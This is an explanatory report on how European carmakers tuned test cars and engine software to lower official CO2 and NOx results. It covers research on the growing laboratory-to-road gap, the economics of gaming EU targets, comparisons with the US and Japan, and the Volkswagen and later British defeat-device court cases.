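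Two of the models had both an older and a newer version. From the older to the newer, the road load on paper fell by 18 per cent for Model 1 and by 6 per cent for Model 2. On the track, the power needed to hold 80 km/h fell by only 7 per cent for Model 1, from 9.78 to 9.06 kilowatts, and rose by 10 per cent for Model 2, from 8.60 to 9.46 kilowatts.

Other differences between the cars complicate the comparison between generations. The newer Model 1 was an estate instead of a saloon, had newer tyres, and was tested at 3 °C instead of 16 °C. Kadijk and Ligterink argue that the rise from 19 to 37 per cent is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the standard deviation among the six newer cars was only 12 points. But with just two older cars, the evidence is suggestive at best. The finding that official road loads were too low is much firmer, because it held for all eight cars.

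Kadijk and Ligterink then put five of the newer cars on a dynamometer and drove the NEDC with both sets of road loads. With the official settings, CO2 emissions were 8 to 14 per cent above the declared value, averaging 11.8 per cent. With the realistic settings, they were 19 to 28 per cent above it, averaging 23.4 per cent. At that average, a car with an official figure of 130 g/km would emit about 160 g/km.

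The cars in this experiment followed the official cycle in a laboratory, with no fast driving, traffic or air conditioning, and still produced a gap of 23 per cent. Some of that has innocent causes, such as extra friction inside a used car, and the 4 per cent deduction accounts for some of it too. But the experiment shows that the gap did not come only from an outdated cycle or from the way people drive.

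### How much of the gap came from tuning?

Estimates for the whole fleet vary widely. In 2012, TNO and other consultancies studied the fall in official CO2 emissions for the European Commission. The average fell by 26.8 g/km between 2002 and 2010, from 167.2 to 140.4, and the study found that 9.1 g/km of this could be due to the way cars were tested, according to the South Tyrolean news site stol.it. Transport & Environment's *At least a third of official car CO2 reductions are not real* states the result more confidently than the passage it quotes, which concludes only that test flexibilities appear to explain the rest of the fall. An estimate of this kind is what remains after subtracting the effect of new technology, so any error in estimating that effect changes the result.

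In the ICCT's 2015 report, Tietge and colleagues attributed more than half of the 2014 gap to flexibilities on the dynamometer and about a quarter to those in the road load. Technology such as stop-start accounted for about a tenth, and other factors such as air conditioning for another tenth. These shares come from a study in which the ICCT and Element Energy, a British consultancy, estimated the effect of each factor from the literature, discussed the estimates with testing experts and multiplied the effects together. This gave a gap of about 10 per cent for 2002 and 35 per cent for 2014, close to the figures from private drivers' fuel records. The match supports the total more than the shares, because an overestimate for one factor can offset an underestimate for another.

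Ligterink and colleagues worked in the other direction. They started with the fuel records and official values of large numbers of cars and used a physical model to separate the causes. They found four of similar size:

- Weather, driving and vehicle weight that differ from those in the test
- Equipment that the test leaves out, such as air conditioning
- Optimised testing within the permitted tolerances
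- Technology that works better on the NEDC than on the road

Only optimised testing and cycle-specific technology had grown since 2007. By this account, improper use of flexibilities does not explain most of the gap for the average car.

Peter Mock and Uwe Tietge of the ICCT co-wrote the TNO report, and TNO's Norbert Ligterink co-wrote the ICCT's, so the disagreement is not between rival groups. Some of it is about labels. The ICCT's dynamometer category includes differences between laboratory and road that already existed in 2002, before much tuning, while TNO counts unrepresentative conditions separately.

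TNO attributes the 40 per cent gap to four causes of 10 points each. Two of those causes did not grow, so they should already have produced a gap of 20 per cent in 2001, but the fuel records for that year show only 8. Ligterink and colleagues explain the difference by errors in the NEDC that happened to cancel out. The test has too much idling and too large a share of cold-engine driving, which made the official figure too high. It also has too little motorway driving and no air conditioning, which made the figure too low. Stop-start systems and better cold-start strategies then removed much of the excess, while the errors that lowered the figure remained.

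*Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe* (Fontaras, Zacharof and Ciuffo, 2017), a review from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirms that driving behaviour, vehicle configuration and traffic strongly influence fuel use. These factors help explain why real consumption exceeds the official figure and why two owners of the same model get different results, but there is little sign in the fuel records that driving or traffic caused the gap to grow.

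The ICCT and TNO agree more closely on why the gap grew than their percentages suggest. The ICCT's report treats road-load tuning and cycle-specific technology as negligible in 2002, and the effect of air conditioning as roughly constant since then. Both accounts therefore attribute most of the increase to manufacturers' choices. They differ over how much of it came from the preparation of test cars and how much from the design of the cars on sale. The experiment with eight cars suggests that preparation played a large role, but it covered too few models to establish the shares for a whole market.

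### Lawful tuning and rule-breaking

Part of the gap would exist even if every manufacturer tested an ordinary car without special preparation. Motorists drive in winter, carry passengers and spend hours at motorway speeds, and the NEDC leaves out nearly all of this. Stop-start systems also add to the gap without any wrongdoing by manufacturers, because they work as advertised but the cycle overstates their benefit.

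The only purpose of charging the battery, choosing the best permitted tyres and declaring 4 per cent less than the measured value was to lower the result. Transport & Environment calls this manipulation. It was lawful wherever the procedure allowed it or did not mention it, and even testing on a sloping track could comply with the letter of the regulation. A manufacturer that declined to use these methods would have reported higher figures than its competitors for equally efficient cars.

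Rule-breaking would mean, for example, reporting a road load that the test car never achieved, or fitting a defeat device, which is software that changes the car's behaviour outside the test. In the 14-car study, Ligterink and colleagues saw no sign of illegal software affecting CO2, whereas diesel cars' NOx emissions could be several times higher in other conditions. The CO2 finding does not account for the 20 g/km they could not explain. Outsiders had little chance of finding out whether such a difference came from lawful preparation or rule-breaking. The EU did not provide for independent retests of CO2, its rules let production cars emit up to 8 per cent more than the approved value, and manufacturers did not have to publish their road loads. For one of the 14 cars, the manufacturer supplied the road load under a non-disclosure agreement, and TNO later erased it from its records.

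## Why manufacturers tuned to the test, and who gained

Manufacturers could have exploited the NEDC's tolerances long before they did. TNO's old test results show little sign of tuning before 2004, and the gap between laboratory and on-road CO2 emissions stayed fairly small until the second half of the decade. A low CO2 figure then became worth far more, as the European Commission proposed binding targets in 2007, the EU made them law in 2009, and several governments began to tax cars by the same laboratory result. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) attributes the growth of the gap to these policies. It also concludes that car buyers on balance gained from the tuning, even if it fooled them.

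### What a gram was worth

A manufacturer that missed its target had to pay for every gram of excess on every car it sold. The rate was €5 for the first g/km, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. In 2007 the average new car had an official figure of 146 g/km, 16 above the target of 130. A manufacturer that stayed at that level would have owed:

5 + 15 + 25 + (13 × 95) = €1,280 per car

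Reynaert and Sallee give the same total in the appendix to the published paper (their 2019 manuscript has €1,250) and compare it with an average car price of €22,250. The EU phased in the targets, requiring 65 per cent of a manufacturer's sales to comply in 2012 and all of them from 2015. Every manufacturer reached the full target by 2014.

While a manufacturer was more than 3 g/km over its target, every 5 g/km it cut from its average saved it €475 per car, or €475 million on a million cars. A test team could get roughly that reduction by lowering the test car's rolling resistance by 30 newtons. Better technology adds to the cost of every car built, while preparing a test car costs the same however many cars of that model the company sells. Engineers can also apply what they learn on one model to the next.

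National taxes applied to individual models. In 2008 France introduced a scheme that taxes cars with high CO2 figures and subsidises those with low ones, and Spain linked its registration tax to CO2. Germany changed its annual car tax in 2009, and the Netherlands changed its tax formulas in 2010. Under these schemes a lower CO2 figure made a car cheaper for the customer, which helped sell it even if the manufacturer was in no danger of a fine.

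### What the Dutch fuel records can prove

Reynaert and Sallee obtained records of 66 million fuel stops between January 2004 and May 2015 from Travelcard, the Dutch fuel-card company whose data TNO and the ICCT had also used. They calculated a gap for each stop from the litres bought and the distance driven since the previous one. Drivers often mistype their odometer readings, so the researchers discarded implausible entries and unreliable accounts, leaving 24 million stops by about 266,000 drivers.

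The table shows the average gap by the year a car type came onto the market, using figures from the published paper's appendix. It counts each type once, however many people drove it.

| Year of release | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 8% |
| 2002 | 11% |
| 2006 | 13% |
| 2008 | 18% |
| 2010 | 26% |
| 2012 | 37% |
| 2014 | 53% |

Reynaert and Sallee calculate from the growing gap between laboratory and on-road fuel consumption that about 65 per cent of the fuel savings measured in the laboratory since the new policies began were false. If the same holds across Europe and each ton of CO2 does $40 of damage, the missing savings were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014.

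Individual fuel stops are better than yearly averages for checking whether traffic or driving habits explain the gap. Cars released in 2008 and 2009 were both on Dutch roads in 2010, in the same weather and traffic, so a difference between their gaps must have another cause. Reynaert and Sallee compared cars this way, allowing for model, fuel type and each driver's yearly distance. The gap for 2014 cars was still 41 percentage points higher than for the oldest cars. Also allowing for the car's age reduced the difference to 34 points. Adding the location of each of the nearly 20,000 fuel stations barely changed the result.

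People might drive an economical car more carelessly because fuel costs them less, which would widen the gap without any tuning. If so, the gap should have grown faster for diesels, which use less fuel. The 2019 manuscript reports no such pattern, but in the published appendix the gap grows by 49 points for diesels and 32 for petrol cars. This check is therefore weaker than presented, and careless driving could have contributed something, although it is hard to see how it could account for the 32-point rise for petrol cars.

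The gap grew at all ten of the largest brands in the sample, and among cars from 2010 to 2014 it was largest at Renault, Toyota and Ford. The average gap grew much more than the spread between models, whose standard deviation rose from 8 points for 1998 cars to 12 for 2014 cars. This is consistent with a target for the manufacturer's average, which gives manufacturers a reason to tune every model, because a gram cut from a small hatchback counts as much as a gram cut from a large saloon that sells equally well.

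This evidence does not prove that the CO2 rules caused the tuning. The best test would compare manufacturers that faced the new rules with similar ones that did not, but the rules applied to everyone who sold cars in the EU. Reynaert and Sallee add that eight years passed between the policy's announcement and its full enforcement, so there was no particular date when it took manufacturers by surprise. The weight adjustment also evened out the burden between companies, which leaves little variation to study. Reynaert and Sallee call their evidence suggestive, but say they cannot think of a plausible alternative explanation.

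The timing also cannot separate the effect of the EU targets from that of the national taxes, because both changed in the same few years. And the break around 2007 was less clean than Reynaert and Sallee describe. They write that no European policy depended directly on the ratings before then, but Britain had graded its annual car tax by CO2 since 2001, and the industry's voluntary commitments used the same figures. In their data, the gap had slowly risen a few points by 2006.

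The policy explanation is persuasive because the NEDC figure already had a commercial use before the targets. For roughly a decade, manufacturers had been required to print it in advertisements and on labels, and a low figure presumably helped to sell cars then too. With that incentive alone, the gap between test and road figures was around 10 per cent. It grew rapidly after governments added fines and taxes.

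Reynaert and Sallee also use "gaming" broadly, to mean the whole increase in the gap, including the part that comes from technology such as stop-start. The targets gave manufacturers a reason to choose such technology as well as to prepare test cars carefully. The 65 per cent is therefore an estimate of how much of the official saving did not occur on the road, and some of it involved no special treatment of the test car.

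### Notches

Some rules provide a clearer test of cause and effect because they contain a notch, a point at which a small change in a measured value causes a jump in tax, duty or legal status. A compute threshold in an AI rule is also a notch. Suppose a country charges €1,000 on every car rated at 150 g/km or more, and nothing on the rest. Cutting a car's rating by 2 g/km saves €1,000 if the car starts at 151, but nothing if it starts at 165 or 149. If the country instead charged €20 per gram, the same cut would save €40 on each of the three cars.

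Suppose there are ten models at each whole number of grams, and that any manufacturer can cheaply take up to 3 g/km off a result. The models at 150, 151 and 152 all move to 149, just below the tax boundary. The statistics then show 40 models at 149 and none at the next three values. Traffic, weather and driving style cannot produce a cluster just below a tax boundary and a gap just above it, so a single year's data is enough to reveal the tuning.

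James Sallee and Joel Slemrod (2012) studied US fuel-economy taxes that rise in steps and found that cars' ratings clustered just on the favourable side of those steps. Reynaert and Sallee credit them with being the first to show that carmakers manipulate fuel-economy ratings in response to incentives. In Japan, the requirement loosens in steps as a car's weight increases, and Koichiro Ito and James Sallee (2018) found that cars clustered at the weights where it becomes easier to meet.

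Cars may cluster just past a notch because manufacturers tuned them to the test, made small real improvements or, in Japan, built heavier cars. To distinguish tuning from the other explanations, Shinsuke Tanaka (2017) compared the gap between official and real fuel use on either side of the notches in the Japanese standard, and found evidence that manufacturers had gamed the test.

The EU's CO2 target has no such notch, because it applies to an average and the fine starts small, so the European evidence has to rest on timing. Under an average, manufacturers gain from tuning every product a little, whereas under a notch they gain only from tuning products close to the threshold.

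### Technology or tuning?

A company can lower its official average in four ways. It can change its prices to sell more of its economical models, offer smaller and less powerful cars, fit better technology, or lower the test result without lowering fuel use on the road. Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, uses data on cars sold between 1998 and 2011 to work out which of these methods manufacturers chose.

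He first estimated how a car's official CO2 depends on its power, weight and size. He then counted any year-to-year drop in the figures for otherwise similar cars as technology. Between 2007 and 2011 the official average, adjusted for weight as in the EU's targets, fell from about 152 to 130 g/km. With technology frozen at its 2007 level, it would have stayed at 152. The kinds of car people bought had hardly changed, so the whole fall came from lower figures for similar cars.

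Reynaert then replaced the official figures with the on-road estimates from his work with Sallee. After 2007, the official figures of comparable cars improved 2.4 percentage points a year faster than before, while the on-road estimates improved only about 0.7 points a year faster. He concludes that about 30 per cent of the acceleration came from real technology and 70 per cent from gaming.

The 70 per cent applies only to the speed-up after 2007, not to all progress since 1998. The data end in 2011, before the gap was widest, and on-road estimates exist for only about a quarter of the car versions he studied. His result does not independently confirm the joint paper's 65 per cent, because both rely on data from the same Dutch fuel cards.

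Reynaert built a model of the European car market to isolate the effect of the EU standard from other changes in those years. The standard was supposed to cut CO2 from new cars by 18 per cent. In the model, the observed mixture of technology and gaming produces a real cut of 5 per cent.

The weight adjustment contributed to this. In Reynaert's simplified version of the formula, the target is:

130 + 0.046 × (average weight in kg − 1,370)

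A manufacturer whose cars weigh 100 kg more than the reference weight is allowed to emit 4.6 g/km more. One that shifts its sales towards lighter cars gets a stricter target, so it gains less from the shift, and technology and tuning become the cheaper options. When Reynaert simulated a flat target of 130 g/km for all manufacturers, they changed their prices and adopted some technology, and real emissions fell by 11 per cent. Germany, whose manufacturers build heavier cars, had lobbied for a steep adjustment for weight, while France and Italy wanted none.

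### Why buyers could gain while the climate lost

The ICCT estimated that the gap costs the buyer of a new car about €400 a year in fuel. Reynaert and Sallee point out that buyers may have recovered some of this through a lower purchase price, because the car would have cost more if the manufacturer had complied honestly.

Their model starts with a single seller and a car that uses more fuel than its official figure. Suppose the car uses 6 litres per 100 km but is labelled at 5. Over 150,000 km, with fuel at €1.30 a litre, the extra fuel costs €1,950.

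Without regulation, a buyer who believes the label is worse off. The car looks €1,950 cheaper to run than it is, so more people want it and the seller can raise the price. Reynaert and Sallee call this the price effect. Some people also buy a car they would have rejected if they had known the truth, which is the choice distortion.

If a new rule limits the car to 5 litres, an honest manufacturer has to make the improvement. If this costs €3,000 per car and the manufacturer passes on 80 per cent of it, the price rises by €2,400. A manufacturer that tunes the car to the test avoids the cost. Its customer pays €2,400 less for the car and €1,950 more for fuel, and so comes out €450 ahead, minus whatever the choice distortion costs. If the improvement cost only €1,500, the customer would save €1,200 on the car and lose €750 overall, plus the cost of the distortion.

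For buyers who believe the label completely, the general result for a small increase in gaming is approximately:

- Without a standard: change in buyers' surplus = −ρβD + β²D′g
- With a binding standard: change in buyers' surplus = (ρk − β)D + β²D′g

D is the number of cars sold, and D′, which is negative, is the change in sales when the price rises by one euro. β is what one extra unit of fuel use costs over the life of the car. The manufacturer saves k in production costs for each unit of improvement it avoids, ρ is the share of a cost change that reaches the price, and g is the amount of gaming so far. The first term in each line is the price effect, and the second is the choice distortion, which is always a loss and grows with gaming. Under a standard, the price effect is positive if ρk is larger than β, so buyers can gain only where the standard requires improvements that cost more than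 the fuel they save.

Reynaert and Sallee simulated the Dutch car market of 2007, using estimates of what buyers in seven countries were willing to pay for. In their main case, the policy requires a 5 per cent cut in average fuel use, and honest manufacturers comply by changing their prices to sell more economical models. Gaming lowers all official fuel-use figures by 5 per cent, and buyers are unaware of it. The table, from their appendix, shows how gaming changes buyers' surplus under different policies, in euros per household.

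| Policy | 3% cut | 5% cut | 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adjusted for weight | +33 | +208 | +609 |
| Flat standard | +4 | +108 | +399 |
| Fuel tax | −25 | −25 | −26 |

For the weight-adjusted standard with a 5 per cent cut, the €208 gain is €225 from lower prices minus €17 from mistaken choices. The stricter the standard, the more buyers save when manufacturers evade it. Under a fuel tax, buyers lose instead, because they pay the tax on every litre regardless of the figure on the label.

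Reynaert and Sallee state in their published abstract that buyers benefit from gaming over a wide range of parameters, but the result depends heavily on what honest compliance would have cost. In their 2019 manuscript, they also let manufacturers comply by fitting better technology. At the low costs engineers had estimated for the European Commission, gaming made buyers €375 worse off, because it deprived them of improvements that would have paid for themselves. At higher assumed costs, buyers gained €73 or €126.

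Reynaert's own study gives a further reason for doubt. He estimates that buyers undervalue future fuel costs when they choose a car. If so, a standard benefits them by giving them more economical cars than they would have picked. The claim that European buyers gained is plausible, but it depends on assuming that fuel-saving technology is expensive and that people choose cars fairly well.

The loss to the climate is easier to establish. In the main simulation, average fuel use is 6.3 per cent higher with gaming than with honest compliance. Undoing a 5 per cent cut accounts for 5.3 points of this (100 is 5.3 per cent more than 95). The rest arises because buyers underestimate their fuel costs and so choose cars that use more fuel. They also buy more cars, and new-car emissions end up slightly higher than with no policy. Buyers of European cars benefit from the lower prices, while most of the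 harm from the extra CO2 falls on people in other countries and later generations.

Reynaert's research brief reports that, in his model, the standard cost buyers and manufacturers more than its CO2 savings were worth. The net benefit becomes slightly positive only when he adds side benefits, such as reduced congestion and local pollution, and the benefit of correcting buyers' neglect of fuel costs. Better enforcement would have made cars more expensive and reduced profits further, but it would also have cut CO2 and other harms much more, and the policy would have made society better off overall.

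### The price of staying honest

Reynaert and Sallee also simulated a market in which only one manufacturer games the test, and repeated this for each manufacturer in turn. Without a CO2 policy, gaming raises that manufacturer's profit by an average of 20 per cent, because its cars appear cheaper to run than its rivals'. With the policy, the gain is 38 per cent, because rivals have to raise the prices of their less efficient models to lower their average emissions. The gaming manufacturer can keep its prices low and take their customers.

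Reynaert and Sallee write in the introduction to their 2019 manuscript that regulation roughly triples the benefit to a firm that is alone in gaming the test, but in their results the benefit a little less than doubles. The same phrase appears in their summary of an April 2018 draft, so it may be left over from earlier simulations.

They also ran the reverse case, in which one manufacturer is honest and the others game the test. The honest manufacturer's profit falls by 10 per cent without the policy and by 16 per cent with it. Even a company that did not want to tune its test cars would therefore have been under heavy pressure to do so once its competitors started. These figures leave out the cost of gaming, including the risk of punishment, which the researchers could not estimate. They suspect that this risk shrank as the practice spread, because a regulator can force one company's cars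 off the market but can hardly do the same to most of the industry.

### Why the gap grew less in the United States and Japan

Other countries also set fuel-economy targets and enforced them with laboratory tests. *From Laboratory to Road International* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2017) compared official and real-world figures for more than 1.5 million cars in four markets. The table gives its averages for new cars in 2014, in g/km converted to the NEDC scale, and the gaps calculated from them.

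| Market | Official | Real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 123 | 169 | 37% |
| United States | 157 | 206 | 31% |
| Japan | 115 | 168 | 46% |
| China | 168 | 209 | 24% |

Europe's gap grew the fastest of the four between 2001 and 2014, although Japan's was larger in 2014. Because a growing gap does more damage than a constant one, the European pattern was more harmful.

The test's design is part of the explanation. China also used the NEDC, and its gap also grew rapidly after 2008. According to Reynaert and Sallee, US rules are much more explicit about the condition of the test car and the test procedure, which leaves less room for tuning. The US compliance test is also unrealistic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a broader set of five test cycles to give buyers a separate, more accurate figure, and regulators adjust the compliance figures before estimating how much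 fuel a new rule will save.

Tietge and colleagues put more weight on enforcement. US authorities verify coast-down results, test cars both from the production line and already in use, and can penalise manufacturers that misstate fuel economy. The EU had no such retests of CO2 and no central authority to order recalls or impose such penalties. It fined manufacturers for high CO2 figures, but those with falsely low figures had little to fear. The gap grew faster after the EU introduced its standards in 2009. In the United States, its growth slowed after the government reintroduced tighter standards in 2012, so targets evidently do not have to produce a growing gap.

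The comparison is weakened by the fact that manufacturers in the United States and Japan were also under less pressure. The US standard for 2016 was equivalent to 152 g/km, compared with Europe's 130 g/km for 2015. Reynaert adds that US manufacturers could trade excess emissions with one another and that Europe's fines rose to higher levels. Japan's manufacturers had already beaten their 2020 target by 2013. Four markets are too few to separate the effect of stricter checks from that of easier targets.

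The Hyundai and Kia case shows how the US checks worked. In 2012 the EPA retested some of the companies' cars and found that they used more fuel than labelled. Its investigation concluded that the companies had picked favourable results from many tests instead of using the average. In 2014 they agreed to pay a civil penalty of $100 million over about 1.2 million cars, and gave up emission credits. Carmakers in Europe routinely chose favourable test conditions in a similar way, but rarely faced consequences.

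The gap between test and real-world results has grown slowly in Japan, but that makes the country's record look better than it is. In 2016 Mitsubishi Motors admitted falsifying the road-load data for 625,000 small cars. Nissan sold most of them under its own name, and its engineers, not the government's, noticed that the figures did not match.

In Europe, the national authorities that approved cars were responsible for catching such practices, and some of them supervised manufacturers that were among their country's largest employers. An evaluation for the European Parliament, which Reynaert cites, attributed responsibility for the enforcement failures to the car-producing member states.

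## Software that recognised the test, and the on-road test that followed

Carmakers lowered their CO2 figures mostly within the rules, but the scandal that broke in September 2015 concerned nitrogen oxides (NOx) and a method the rules forbade. Volkswagen had sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised the official test, kept NOx emissions low during the test and let them rise on the road.

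In *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, a High Court ruling in London on other manufacturers' diesels, Cockerill (2026) explains why controlling NOx has drawbacks. NOx forms most readily at high temperature and pressure. The usual remedy is exhaust gas recirculation (EGR), in which a valve feeds part of the exhaust back into the cylinders. This gas contains little oxygen and cools the combustion, so less NOx forms, but the engine burns more fuel and makes more soot. Many Euro 6 cars also treat the exhaust with either a lean NOx trap, which stores NOx and has to purge it at intervals, or selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which injects a urea solution.

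The engine's computer adjusts all this from moment to moment, following settings that engineers choose. A manufacturer can therefore trade NOx against fuel economy, comfort or engine wear by changing software alone.

### Two bans in almost the same words

The United States and the EU both banned defeat devices long before 2015. In the ICCT briefing *Defeat devices under the U.S. and EU passenger vehicle emissions testing regulations*, Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) compare the two texts and find only trivial differences. Both cover "any element of design" that senses temperature, speed, gear or any other parameter to switch on, adjust, delay or switch off part of the emission control system. Such an element counts as a defeat device if it makes that system less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect in normal use.

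Both laws also allow nearly the same exceptions. A manufacturer may weaken emission controls to protect against damage or accidents, to start the engine, or in conditions that the official test largely covers.

Enforcement differed much more. A manufacturer applying for approval in the United States must list every device of this kind, state what it senses and controls, and explain why it is not a defeat device. The EPA can reject the explanation and refuse approval. In 2016 it could also fine a manufacturer up to $37,500 per car. For the roughly 500,000 cars in the first Volkswagen case, the maximum would be almost $19 billion.

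The EU's implementing rules did not set out how manufacturers should disclose such devices or apply for an exception, and did not assign any authority to review them. In *The VW NOx Emissions Group Litigation*, an earlier High Court ruling, Waksman (2020) notes that manufacturers had to supply information that included the entry "Exhaust gas recirculation: yes/no". Manufacturers could also choose which country's authority to approach, and usually chose the one in their home country.

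Member states set the penalties and should have reported them to the European Commission by January 2009. Seven years later, according to Muncrief and colleagues, only 18 of the 28 had given the Commission even cursory information. In the United States, concealing a setting was itself illegal, even if nobody had measured the manufacturer's cars, whereas a European authority had to suspect that a setting was hidden before it would know to ask about it.

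The EPA had used these powers before. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to a settlement worth about $1 billion. Their engines passed the official test, but the software changed the timing of fuel injection during steady motorway driving, which saved fuel and raised NOx.

### How Volkswagen was caught

The discovery began in 2013, when the ICCT commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars built for the stricter American limit. The ICCT expected the cars to be clean on the road and wanted to show this to European regulators. The researchers drove them on ordinary roads in California with a portable emissions measurement system (PEMS), an exhaust analyser carried on the car.

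Two Volkswagens, a Jetta and a Passat, passed on a chassis dynamometer. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted NOx and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The American limit was 43.5 mg/km, so the Jetta emitted roughly 650 to 1,500 mg/km. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed near or below the limit, so the roads or the instruments were unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

The university published its results in 2014, and the EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulators then tested updated cars and still found too much NOx. The company did not admit that it had used a defeat device until the agencies signalled that they would not approve its next diesel models without an adequate explanation. On 18 September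 2015 the EPA issued a notice of violation.

According to that notice, which Muncrief and colleagues summarise, the software detected tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering position was a useful signal because nobody steers a car while its wheels turn on a dynamometer. A second notice, in November, covered about 85,000 cars with larger engines. Their software used a timer to run a low-NOx mode for the length of the American test, then left that mode immediately.

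European cars had a version for the NEDC. Waksman describes two sets of engine settings, Mode 1 for low NOx and Mode 2 for comfort and fuel economy. The engine started in Mode 1 only under approximately these conditions:

- Coolant between 18 and 50 °C, and fuel between 18 and 40 °C
- Oil and outside air between 18 and 32 °C
- Air pressure above 890 hectopascals, which means an altitude below about 1,000 metres

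An NEDC laboratory, at 20 to 30 °C, met all the conditions for starting in Mode 1. The car then switched to Mode 2 if the driver pressed the accelerator beyond a set point. Some models also compared the distance covered with the time elapsed, and switched if the result fell outside a set range around the NEDC values. A car on that cycle has gone only about 4 km after 13 minutes, so most journeys outside a city would soon leave that range. The car then stayed in Mode 2 until someone switched off the engine and restarted it in the right conditions.

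Volkswagen's lawyers told the court that engineers had struggled to meet the Euro 5 limit in time with the 2.0-litre engine. They said the smaller engines got the same function partly for consistency. Waksman thought this answer explained little and considered the real purpose obvious, because the cars passed the test in Mode 1 and would have failed it in Mode 2.

In Europe, Volkswagen denied that this was illegal. Its representatives told a British parliamentary committee that EU law neither required manufacturers to declare software nor forbade a car to recognise a test. They also argued that EGR was not part of the emission control system in Euro 5 cars, which would have meant that the ban did not cover their main means of controlling NOx. The High Court rejected the argument in 2020.

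Waksman lists a fine of $2.8 billion against Volkswagen in the United States. German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion and its subsidiary Audi €800 million, both for failures of supervision. An Australian judge refused to approve an agreed fine of A$75 million and raised it to A$125 million. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, a Norwegian news report from July 2026, puts Volkswagen's total fines and compensation at over €32 billion, mostly in the United States, although only about one in twenty of the affected cars was sold there. More than 8 million were in Europe.

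### What other makers' cars emitted

Several European governments retested popular diesels after the scandal. The Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Testing Programme* (2016) gave Britain's results for 38 cars, half Euro 5 and half Euro 6. The department took the cars from hire fleets so that manufacturers could not prepare them, and used independent laboratories.

To check for software that recognised the test, engineers varied the NEDC. They ran it with a warm engine instead of a cold one, ran it twice in a row, and drove the fast part first. On a track, they repeated the cycle at normal speed and at 10 per cent above it. A car that responds only to speed and load should give broadly similar results, while one with software that detects the official pattern may switch to its other settings when the pattern changes.

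The engineers first tried this on a Škoda known to have Volkswagen's software. Its NOx emissions were low on the warm NEDC and much higher when the engineers ran the parts of the cycle in reverse order, even for the same stretches of driving. They found no such pattern in cars from outside the Volkswagen group.

Those cars still emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory. The table gives the averages in milligrams of NOx per kilometre.

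| | Euro 5 | Euro 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit in the official test | 180 | 80 |
| NEDC, cold engine (the official test) | all within the limit, allowing 5% for wear | 41 |
| NEDC, warm engine | about 218 | 78 |
| Road | 1,135 | 500 |
| Best and worst car on the road | about 3 and 10 times the limit | under 2 and over 12 times the limit |

On average, both generations emitted six times their limits on the road. The tighter Euro 6 limit still reduced road emissions by 56 per cent, in step with the cut in the limit. But the Department for Transport reports that over the longer period from 2000 to 2014, NOx limits fell by 85 per cent while road emissions fell by only about 40 per cent.

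The track results were the most awkward for manufacturers. Euro 5 cars that followed the NEDC outdoors with a warm engine emitted on average more than five times as much NOx as they did in the laboratory at the same speeds. The measuring equipment and a passenger added about 220 kg, but the department estimated that this could raise NOx by at most 10 per cent. Cars tested on colder days generally emitted more.

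Manufacturers explained that they reduce EGR in cold weather because moisture condenses in the valve and pipes, traps soot and can eventually block them. The investigators saw evidence that this could damage engines, but could not tell whether any particular manufacturer had reduced EGR more than necessary. The official test took place in a warm laboratory, but the average temperature in Britain is about 9 °C. Engineers could therefore weaken the NOx controls for much of the year without affecting the official result.

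The British programme usually tested one car per model, and weather and traffic varied between road tests, so the results cannot be used to rank the models. It could also detect only software that reacted to the changes the engineers made. A decade later, the High Court found that some Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën cars did have devices that recognised the test. The British engineers had tested both makes, though not necessarily the models concerned.

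### Tuning to a test and detecting it

Volkswagen's software detected the test and changed the engine's behaviour in response. A manufacturer can get a similar result without detecting the test by designing emissions controls to work well at the test's temperatures and speeds and less well elsewhere. The range of temperatures in which exhaust gas recirculation (EGR) works fully is called a thermal window. A car with such a window is also clean on the road when the temperature is within that range.

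The Court of Justice of the EU has interpreted the ban broadly. Its first major ruling, in December 2020, came from a French criminal investigation of a carmaker known in court as Company X. The court decided that EGR is part of the emission control system, and that keeping an engine from ageing or clogging does not justify a defeat device. In July 2022 it ruled that software that let EGR work fully only between 15 and 33 °C was a defeat device, and that the exception for engine protection cannot cover a device that would operate for most of the year. In March 2023, in a case against Mercedes-Benz, it ruled that EU law entitles buyers to compensation if such a device has caused them damage.

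In 2020, Daimler, then the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle US claims over its diesels.

In the largest British case, about 1.6 million owners are suing many manufacturers. The first trial examined 20 sample cars from Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan, in which the owners alleged about 40 defeat devices. According to Cockerill, they claimed that only about seven of these recognised the test, and none was the same as Volkswagen's.

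Both sides took extreme positions. The owners' reading of the law would outlaw a device that briefly cut exhaust gas recirculation by a fraction of a percentage point at −10 °C, and nearly every Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel would contain an illegal device. Some manufacturers' arguments would allow almost anything as long as the car passed the test.

In July 2026 Cockerill rejected most of the owners' allegations. According to the High Court's official summary, *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026), she held that a defeat device must sense some feature of the test, and its purpose must be to make the emission controls work better during the test than outside it. Showing that the controls work less well on the road is not enough. Both sides accepted that these cars did not have to meet the NOx limit outside the test.

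A second judge has since summarised the consequences. Under this reading, writes Constable (2026), in *Various Claimants v Mercedes-Benz Group AG and others*, devices that merely optimise a car for the NEDC are lawful. Two devices failed even this narrower test:

- **The Mercedes coolant device.** The engine's thermostat normally keeps coolant away from the radiator until it reaches 95 °C. Mercedes added a control that operated in the air temperatures and pressures of the NEDC, with a timer that ran slightly longer than the cycle. The company's expert had no credible explanation for this.
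- **The Peugeot-Citroën injection device.** It split the main injection of fuel in two when seven conditions were met, all of which coincided with the most demanding part of the NEDC. Its main purpose was to reduce noise and soot, but in road tests it operated for only one second.

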